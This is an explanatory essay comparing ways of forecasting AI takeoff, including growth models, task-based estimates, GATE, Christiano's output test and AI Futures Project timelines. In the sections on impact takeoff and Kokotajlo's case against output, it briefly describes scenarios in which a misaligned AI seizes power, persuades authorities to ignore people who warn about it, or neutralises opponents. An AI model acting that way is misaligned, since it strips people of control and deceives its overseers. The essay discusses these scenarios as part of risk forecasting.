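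AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more workers, and more workers to more ideas. A society can't use its output to produce more adult workers next year, but it could use that output to build more AI systems. In Davidson's review, a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can substitute well enough for people, including models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century.

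This argument supports the forecast that growth could accelerate sharply if AI can do people's work, but it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to. In Roodman's model, the median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065, but the model assumes that the old feedback still operates. Davidson concluded that nobody should trust its predictions unless AI can replace human workers. His later compute model also gives a median of 2043 for full automation, but the agreement is close to a coincidence, because the output series contains no information about how hard AI is to build.

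Davidson's explanation of the past is also open to dispute. Most research on very long-run growth describes one large jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of continuous acceleration, and the 19th-century data that Roodman's model failed to predict fit that view better. But a study of five regions that had been isolated from each other found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. The feedback loop predicts this result, although a region like Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Even if growth rose in jumps, another jump could still happen.

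### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He thought AI had a better than 30% chance of becoming capable enough in time and that, if it did, growth had a better than one in three chance of exceeding 30% a year. Without such AI, he thought growth would most likely slow. Exponential growth in the number of researchers has only kept income growth steady, and the number of researchers will rise more slowly as population growth falls.

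Economists have been far more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed them only 20th-century growth data and didn't mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the subject at six out of ten. Their answers are better evidence about ordinary growth than about growth with AI that can do most jobs.

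One objection is that 30% annual growth is far outside the historical range. China, one of the fastest-growing large economies in history, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and it was catching up with technology that already existed. Davidson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900. This answers the objection only in part, because the historical record also shows long gaps between those increases.

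He took practical limits more seriously. Regulation, the transport of materials, slow physical experiments and people's capacity to adapt could each hold growth below 30%. But some businesses already grow that fast, removing a limit would be extremely profitable, and one country could be enough. He thought such a bottleneck was less than 50% likely to prevent 30% growth, but he had spent little time on the question.

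### Adding up the tasks

The task-based approach doesn't need ancient data. Its best-known low estimate is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of the economy affect the total:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

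Suppose AI affects tasks worth a tenth of the economy and makes them 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, or about 2% more output with the same resources.

Acemoglu combined earlier estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that about 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years. Multiplying the two gives an affected share of 4.6% of the economy. He concluded that total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital can produce, would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. This implies an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected tasks.

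The formula is a reasonable way to value small savings on work that people already do, but it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Most importantly, it doesn't forecast AI's abilities. The share of tasks comes from studies of what AI could do at the time, so a large improvement in AI would require a new share. Acemoglu's small result is weak evidence against takeoff because it largely assumes that takeoff doesn't happen within the decade.

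### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that are automated. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which leads to more automation and higher output. Society then invests part of the added output in more chips and research.

Compute has two uses in the model. Training determines which tasks AI can do at all, and running the trained AI determines how much of each task it does. *GATE* expresses the second quantity in "digital workers":

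digital workers on a task = compute for running AI on the task ÷ compute needed to do one person's work

If a task requires 10¹⁵ operations per second to match one person, a data centre that devotes 10²⁰ operations per second to it supplies 100,000 digital workers. Harder tasks need more compute per worker. Within limits, an AI system with too little training for a task can sometimes do it by using more compute on each attempt. A company therefore has to choose between a larger training run, which reduces the compute each digital worker needs, and keeping more chips free to run the workers.

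The model then combines all tasks into one total:

task total = (average of *q*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

*q* is the number of people and digital workers doing each task. The parameter ρ is negative, which makes tasks complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. With ρ = −1, the formula is the harmonic mean, which a single low value can pull down sharply. If nine tasks have 1,000 workers each and the tenth has one, the ordinary average is about 900, but the harmonic mean is about 10. Output depends on the formula's result, equipment, and a fixed factor such as land.

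Some of the model's assumptions speed up growth. An imaginary planner who wants to maximise people's long-run consumption makes all the investment decisions and, by default, foresees how AI will develop. People who lose a task to AI move at once to tasks that AI can't do. Users can instead limit each person to one kind of task permanently, or make the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires. Other simplifications slow growth or have an unclear effect. The model has no technological progress outside AI, no shortage of training data and no new kinds of work.

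*GATE* uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks automated, so its forecasts of when growth will accelerate are only as reliable as its estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Cotra and Davidson had to guess the same uncertain threshold, and forecasting output instead of capability does not remove it.

### One economy, two answers

Acemoglu's inputs give almost the same answer in *GATE*'s equations as in his own. Suppose ρ is −1, labour accounts for 60% of costs, and the amount of equipment is fixed. These are illustrative round numbers, not the model's defaults. A 14% cost saving then means each affected task needs 24% less labour. If this applies to 4.6% of tasks, output rises by about 0.7%.

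The table uses the same equations but varies the share of tasks AI helps with and how much it helps. "Unlimited" means there are so many digital workers that the automated tasks no longer limit output.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI saves 24% of the labour | Unlimited AI workers; people stay in their old tasks | Unlimited AI workers; people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 3% | 6% |
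| 20% | 3% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% | 52% | 130% |
| 90% | 16% | 300% | 1,500% |

Unlimited AI workers raise output by only 6% if they can do 4.6% of tasks, Acemoglu's share, but 16-fold if they can do 90%. The share of tasks therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two results. An economist who used Acemoglu's share but accepted everything else in *GATE* would still expect a small effect.

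Explosive growth requires both that AI automate most tasks and that AI workers be far more plentiful than the people they replace. If AI saves only 24% of the labour, automating 90% of tasks raises output by 16%. In *GATE* these conditions usually occur together, because an increase in effective compute widens the range of tasks AI can automate and supplies more digital workers.

These figures are one-off increases, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. In the last column, automating half of all tasks over ten years adds 8.7% a year to growth, while automating 90% adds 32%. If automating the 90% takes thirty years, it adds about 10% a year. Davidson's review similarly notes that in task-based models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so growth stays high only if automation continues. More equipment would make the increases larger, but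 the cost of expanding it quickly would spread them over more years.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose developing a medicine takes two years of design and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes design instantaneous, development still takes eight years, and the same laboratory can finish only 1.25 times as many medicines per decade. Making design a thousand times faster would shorten development hardly more than making it ten times faster.

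Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2017 model that Davidson discusses. In their model, growth is limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve, so if AI can't do one such task, growth can't remain explosive. The task need not be technically difficult, since people may want a human to do it, as with some kinds of care.

Weak links also reduce AI's measured importance as it improves. When tasks are complements and AI makes some of them abundant, the price of those tasks falls and people spend a growing share of their income on everything else. An AI that did half of all work almost for free could account for very little of the value of output. Output statistics would correctly show that the remaining human work limited production, but would be a poor guide to what the AI could do.

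The effect of weak links depends on ρ. In the example above, where ρ is −1, half of tasks are automated and people move to the rest, output rises by 130%. Lowering ρ to −4, which makes tasks depend on each other much more strongly, reduces the rise to about 70%. At 90% automation, the same change reduces the increase from 16-fold to between fivefold and sixfold. Davidson's compute model has the same structure. *GATE*'s task formula gives his largest research boost, 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³, when ρ is −0.5 and people can move freely.

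A weak link limits how high output can go, but that limit may be very high. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the people who once did them can all work on the other 10%, and output can rise 16-fold before reaching the limit. A 16-fold rise over a decade would count as explosive growth by Davidson's definition. Partial automation can't sustain such growth forever, as sceptics say, but to rule it out altogether they also have to argue that the automated share will stay well below 90%, that it will rise slowly, or that people can't move to the remaining tasks.

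### The case for measuring output

The best argument for forecasting output is that it measures what AI achieves, not just what it could achieve. A model that can do a lawyer's work adds nothing to output until courts, clients and firms allow its use. Output reflects that delay, while time horizons and benchmark scores don't. Output also weights each task by what people will pay for it, so forecasters don't have to choose how much coding should count relative to medical care. And unlike a benchmark score, it has no maximum.

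Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a version of this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

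If organisational change is the slowest step in AI's effect on the economy, a forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon to one working year and then predicts a transformed economy has left that step out. American factories were slow to benefit from electrification, which supports this view. In the terms of the task models, organisational change is a weak link that matters more as AI improves.

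The same delay makes output a poor warning of rapid progress inside AI companies. AI research employs a very small share of the world's workers. If it makes up 0.1% of all labour tasks, automating it completely would directly raise world output by about 0.12% under the most generous assumptions in the table. That increase would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year changes in growth, even though AI would by then be doing all the work of improving AI.

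AI companies also face fewer organisational obstacles than most of their customers. They build the tools they use, and an AI system can write their training code without an outside client having to change its procedures. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with this, but it isn't evidence that hospitals or construction firms were changing. Kapoor and his colleagues themselves take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

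Research also has weak links. Experiments need chips, which come from factories that the wider economy has to build and power, and METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training. *GATE* can represent the dependence on chips. But in its model, AI progress feeds back into research through output, because the planner funds research from what the economy produces. It is therefore poorly suited to a case in which AI speeds up research while output has hardly changed.

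For Cotra's milestone of 30% growth, output is by definition the right quantity to extrapolate, and slow adoption is a good reason to expect a later date. For an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, output is a lagging measure. In 2021 Davidson took the absence of unusual macroeconomic trends as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about twenty years. This assumes that such trends would appear long in advance. In his later simulations, AI typically went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, so unusual trends in output might appear only a few years before explosive growth.

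## How the chosen quantity defines a fast takeoff

Forecasters who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may be timing the growth of different quantities. The best-known test, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), uses world output. Under this test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. The periods cannot overlap because any four-year period containing a one-year doubling would meet the condition automatically.

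Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that even the worse version would transform the economy. He thought AI that could produce 50% annual growth would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%.

A slow takeoff in this sense would still be faster than any growth in history, since at 3% a year output takes 23 years to double. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human workers, so world output is the sum of AI's output and people's, and AI's output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from matching people's to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output rises from about 1% of people's to 100%, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth supplies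 the rest of the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow only about 1.5-fold, plus ordinary growth, in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast.

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson turned the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He called a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. No ratio in Roodman's data since 3000 BCE is above 3. Davidson's best guess was that AI would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

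Other definitions don't use output. Davidson's main definition is the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, and his median estimate is about three years. The AI Futures Project measures the time from automated coding to superintelligence, whereas the classic definition starts at AGI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that the starting point matters. People who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weak version of it, which makes their expected takeoff look longer.

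Other definitions are based on how many years of progress, at the old pace, fit into one calendar year. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is a measurement of this kind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects automated research to "compress so much progress into a single year" that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This measure is a rate, so a definition that uses it also needs a duration. A tenfold pace that lasts a month adds only nine months of progress.

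Cotra applies the same measure to physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She imagines AI in 2028 that can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work, including making its own chips, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all, because they think AI will speed up science only modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

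### One invented history

The following history is invented, but it shows how much the definition matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. |
| January 2031 | A company has an Automated Coder. |
| July 2031 | AI does all AI research. |
| October 2031 | AI can automate every cognitive task. |
| January 2032 | AI is superintelligent. |
| 2033 | Growth in world output rises above 3% for the first time. |
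| 2040 | World output doubles within one year for the first time. |

During 2031, AI advances as much as it would have in ten years at the pace of 2025. In 2032, physical technology makes three years' worth of progress. Regulation, construction times and cautious customers delay the economic effects. From 2033 to 2040, yearly growth in output is 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 100%.

| Definition | Result | Verdict |
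|---|---|---|
| Christiano's output test | Output rises 2.2-fold from 2034 to 2037, before the one-year doubling in 2040 | Slow |
| Davidson's ratio of doubling times | One doubling at 3% growth takes 23 years and the next takes 4.2, a ratio of 5.6 | Fast |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years and nine months | Slightly slower than Davidson's median |
| From Automated Coder to superintelligence | One year | Fast |
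| Years of AI progress in one year | Ten in 2031 | Fast |
| Years of progress in physical technology in one year | Three in 2032 | Far slower than Cotra's fast view |

Two forecasters could agree on every event in this history and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. Even the two tests based on output give opposite results, because Christiano's test depends only on whether a four-year doubling happens, while Davidson's ratio also depends on how abruptly growth departed from its old rate.

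Davidson's results are close to the border between slow and fast takeoff. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives a median doubling time for world output of 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. If these medians described a single history, output would not quite double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test.

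### Capability and impact

Davidson distinguishes the speed of capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from the speed of impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. In the invented history, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow, because the obstacles to using AI disappear only gradually.

Impact takeoff can also be faster than capability takeoff. If companies adopt more advanced AI more quickly than they adopted earlier AI, the economic effects of several generations may arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, suddenly seizes power.

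Impact also varies by field. An army might adopt AI much sooner than a hospital, so the same capability takeoff could produce a fast military takeoff and a slow medical one. Davidson thought impact probably mattered more than capability but was harder to forecast, because it depends on more things.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects AI's capability to grow faster than its economic impact, predicting that in most possible futures superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and he thinks going from expert level to better than the best human is a smaller step. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. These games are a favourable comparison, since a program can play millions of them against itself and always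 gets a clear result.

### Kokotajlo's case against output

If AI capability does grow faster than its economic impact, output may be the wrong quantity to track. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who uses output as a proxy for the point of no return has to show that the abilities and delays are similar.

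He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the world economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies must design and test products and build factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. A misaligned AI might only have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it, which would give it time to grow stronger.

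Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear whose culture and values would spread across the world. But world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

He also described a future in which Christiano's test would be misleading. A government gathers its country's computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff counts as slow even though people lost control almost at once. In the invented history above, people could likewise have lost control in January 2032, while output was still growing at 3% a year.

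Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff speed by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff counts as slower if small failures give warning of large ones, AI systems are varied, many people are worried, several developers are close together, and technology has already changed the world in important ways. He admitted that this definition has no precise criteria. It may describe what matters better than output does, but it can't be plotted. The dates in the invented history are also not enough to apply it.

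Kokotajlo reported a year later that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano's best argument was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so a company could put a system to use and raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This addresses the objection about slow factories and product testing, at least for software, but is weaker for a system that gains political power without selling anything.

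The historical example is also open to dispute. In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader thought that growth of 0.14% a year was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that his output figures seemed to contradict this, possibly because the reader's figures were for population. He added that he had chosen 1700 because an acceleration first became visible then, and that European dominance was already settled by that date. But if growth had started to rise earlier, the example shows only that the rise was hard to notice at the time.

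Matthew Barnett, another commenter, strengthened Kokotajlo's case by pointing to research on steam engines, electricity and computers. Such technologies can reduce output at first, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit.

Davidson accepted that economic signs might appear only long after dangerous abilities, but he still used output to measure impact because it correlates with military power and technological progress. He also thought it reasonable to attribute a large acceleration in growth to AI if there was no other obvious cause. These are good reasons to use output to confirm a takeoff afterwards.

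Christiano's recent forecasts have moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so a takeover that soon would happen before a slow takeoff could begin by Christiano's test. Christiano was forecasting a risk, which doesn't show that Kokotajlo was right about the order of events.

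### How long AI Futures Project takeoffs last

AI 2027 forecasts a takeoff of about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Lifland explained in his AXRP interview that the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each step between milestones without AI, then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up research. If people would need three years and AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. They assumed the company would get no additional chips.

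Limited computing power might not prevent such a takeoff. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the forecasters asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but the same amount of compute, and most said somewhat faster. In the forecast, these modest gains build on each other until AI is superintelligent.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model with slower takeoffs than the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance of doing so within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and production. Part of the difference from AI 2027 comes from starting at a weaker milestone, but even from the same starting point, the new model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as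 the AI 2027 model's median.

The main cause was a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the old ratio and 45 at the new one. The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which keeps progress going when the feedback from improving research taste is weak and makes very slow takeoffs less likely.

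In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median for the same period was about two years, and he gave roughly a 20% chance that it would last more than ten. He warned against calculating the length of a takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates for an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were three years apart, but his median time between them was 1.25 years.

The gap between the median dates of two milestones can be longer than the median takeoff because both waits could be very long. Suppose an Automated Coder is equally likely to take 1, 5 or 30 years, and the next milestone is equally likely to follow 6 months, 1 year or 10 years later, independently of the first wait. The median time from now is 5 years for the first milestone and 11 years for the second. These medians are six years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

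Forecasts of timing and speed then changed for different reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, Lifland and colleagues allowed for the time needed to retrain AI, which made their forecast takeoff somewhat slower, while Lifland's new estimates of research taste had the opposite effect.

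Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that year, capped the length of takeoff in many simulations because AI would probably also speed up chip production. In a quarter of them, he set a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks the model had missed.

In November, Lifland and colleagues made a much larger revision to their forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's findings implied. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They also cited a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. A takeoff as short as the one in AI 2027 therefore seemed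 plausible to them again.

### What a shared definition would settle

In the invented history, the dispute ends once everyone says which period they are timing. The same is true when one person measures from a weak form of AGI and another from full automation. But agreeing on a definition can't settle how long it takes to turn capability into output, which is what Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

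Forecasters who all measure takeoff as the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence can still expect it to take anywhere from months to decades. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) identifies three questions they would have to resolve: how large the returns to software research are, whether finding better algorithms requires fast-growing compute, and how much the time needed to train models slows progress.

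The AI Futures Model expresses the returns with two numbers, *M* and *β*. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*M*, and the next one requires 10^*β* times as much accumulated research. With a fixed supply of chips, this gives approximately:

length of next tenfold gain ÷ length of last one = 10^(*β* − *M*)

If *β* is 1 and *M* is 1.5, each tenfold gain takes about a third as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until it nears some physical limit. If *M* is 0.5 instead, each gain takes about three times as long as the one before. Nobody has measured *M* directly, so the forecasters infer it from surveys about how much researchers differ in taste and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields.

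Research taste may be more than one skill. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the group's November model by dividing it into two. The first skill is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because the full-scale run shows whether it judged correctly. The second is judging whether a higher score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the group's rate, but in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast. METR's finding that models lag on work requiring judgement makes the slower rate believable, but it doesn't show that a sixth is the right figure.

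The limits set by compute are just as uncertain. A company with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Lifland's model omitted this possibility, which he thought might shorten takeoff. But if the most valuable algorithms can be discovered only in very large training runs, takeoff will depend on how quickly companies can build and power new data centres.

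## Changing the quantity and changing the parameters, one at a time

Two forecasters can predict the date of the same milestone by extrapolating different quantities. They usually choose different parameters and thresholds too, so comparing their dates doesn't show which difference caused the gap. A better test is to change one thing at a time. If the choice of quantity causes most of the disagreement, a forecaster who switches quantities should get a very different date, and forecasters who extrapolate the same quantity should get similar dates.

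### One team, two methods

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated the time horizon. The other extrapolated scores on RE-Bench and added time for each gap between that benchmark and real work. The forecasters from FutureSearch used only the second method. The table gives the median dates, including Lifland's corrected dates from May 2025.

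| Forecaster | Time horizon | Benchmark and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | – | January 2032 |

Switching methods moved Lifland's date by 16 months in April and 13 months in May, and Jurkovic got 2027 with both methods. But forecasters using the benchmark method got dates ranging from 2027 to 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses that method, so FutureSearch's later date came from its inputs.

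Lifland's corrections in May delayed his two forecast dates by 18 and 15 months, about as much as switching methods did. The largest correction was for diminishing returns to research, which both models had handled badly. That correction alone delayed the time horizon forecast by 13 months and the benchmark forecast by eight.

The two methods overlap, so their agreement is less impressive. In his benchmark forecast, Lifland relied partly on METR's doubling times to estimate the largest gap, the 18 months out of 43 that AI needs to progress to month-long tasks. In the time horizon forecast, he raised the required time horizon from six months to ten years partly to allow for the other gaps, such as working without ready-made tests.

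### Three quantities in August 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 are a better test, because time horizon, coding uplift and revenue are less closely related. Lifland and colleagues used each to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three methods without working out the dates they implied, and the model gave nearly the same date each time. He took this as some reason to be more confident.

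Forecasts varied more between people than between methods. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, still two years apart, although the two men shared a model and most of their evidence. When a reader of the August forecasts remarked that the two were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

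Kokotajlo's fourth method compares AI progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which came out in April 2025 and had AI automating coding about 21 months later. Dividing 21 months by the relative pace gives a new length of time, counted from April 2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, coding automation takes 28 months and arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months and arrives in early 2028.

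This method is much more sensitive to the choice of quantity, because it averages many measures that have advanced at different rates. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The 58% figure gives a date of April 2028, and the 84% figure gives May 2027.

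The forecast dates vary more when each measure is extrapolated alone. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the central predicted pace, which implies coding automation in December 2026. The group estimated that progress in uplift was only 17% of what had been predicted. At that rate, coding automation would arrive in 2035.

The second date is misleading, though. Uplift appears so far behind largely because the forecasters later decided they had overestimated it at the scenario's start. When Kokotajlo extrapolated uplift directly from his revised estimate of its current level, with a five-month doubling time, he got 2028. The seven-year gap between that date and 2035 comes from using the same quantity in two different ways.

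### Six methods in November 2026

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, with six methods.

| Method | What it projects | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | Effective compute and research taste, with feedback | February 2027 |
| Straight line through research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
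| Uplift per index point | How much each further point on the ECI adds to AI's speed-up of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Software progress that sustains its own acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, but not all of that comes from the choice of quantity. The two earliest methods both depend on research taste. The full model gives the earlier date because it usually starts from a higher level of taste (in the median case, that of a median human researcher) and lets AI accelerate research further. The full model gave a later date when the forecasters also required its simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

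One assumption also moves the third method's date by five months. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI provided no meaningful speed-up a year earlier. Excluding the full model, the methods' dates span about a year, from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date comes from fitting a plain exponential curve to staff reports. The forecasters thought the curve might be too cautious and the reports might be too optimistic.

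Several of these methods also share an uncertain input, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's capabilities index, and about 29 a year since October 2025. At 29 points a year, a 30-point gap takes about a year to close. Under METR's alternative assumptions, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, so the same gap could take from eight to 22 months. That range is about as wide as the range between methods, and switching to another method that uses the same estimate doesn't remove it.

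People who accepted the evidence still drew different conclusions. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, while all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it likely. He thought many people were reacting to news they should have taken into account months earlier.

### Comparing models built on different quantities

The methods so far come from one small group. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the group's December 2025 model and compared it with forecasts built on other quantities. With up-to-date inputs, Davidson's compute model gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, which also starts from effective compute, gave 2034 with its median parameters. With Lifland's parameters, the group's own model, which relied on the time horizon, gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder.

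Extrapolating revenue gave a similar date. Leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly today's world output, at the end of 2031. The calculation is crude, because every earlier technology industry stopped growing so fast long before it made up most of the economy.

These dates are within about six years of each other, although the milestones differ. Changing only the growth rate can move the revenue date by about four years. Revenue reaches $100 trillion in 2033 if it grows threefold a year, as OpenAI's had at its slowest, and in 2029 if it grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had.

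METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) removed the time horizon altogether. Kwa, who built this model, kept the main ideas of the AI Futures Model but reduced its 33 parameters to eight. He objected that changing only how the time horizon curve bends could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In Kwa's model, effective compute determines the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so automating a share *f* of the tasks makes research labour 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive, which is the smallest boost in Davidson's model. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. He left out superexponential growth and never let AI automate the last fraction of the work. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032, so removing the original forecast's central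 quantity hardly changed its conclusion.

The new model is also sensitive to its parameters. One is how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73% (one unit of log-odds), which Kwa puts between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 units, so it requires between 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold growth. If effective compute kept growing at the model's starting rate of thirteenfold a year (2.6-fold from hardware and fivefold from software), this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa found that this parameter and the one for diminishing returns to software research had the largest effects on the date, which moved past 2036 only when both were unfavourable.

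### Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what has happened since, using a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who drew on recent data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency actually rose about 200% a year, or tripled. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 50,000.

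Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The image recognition task in her main source had become easy by the end of that study, and later research found that efficiency can improve ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. She had also assumed a slower rate of progress than her main source found.

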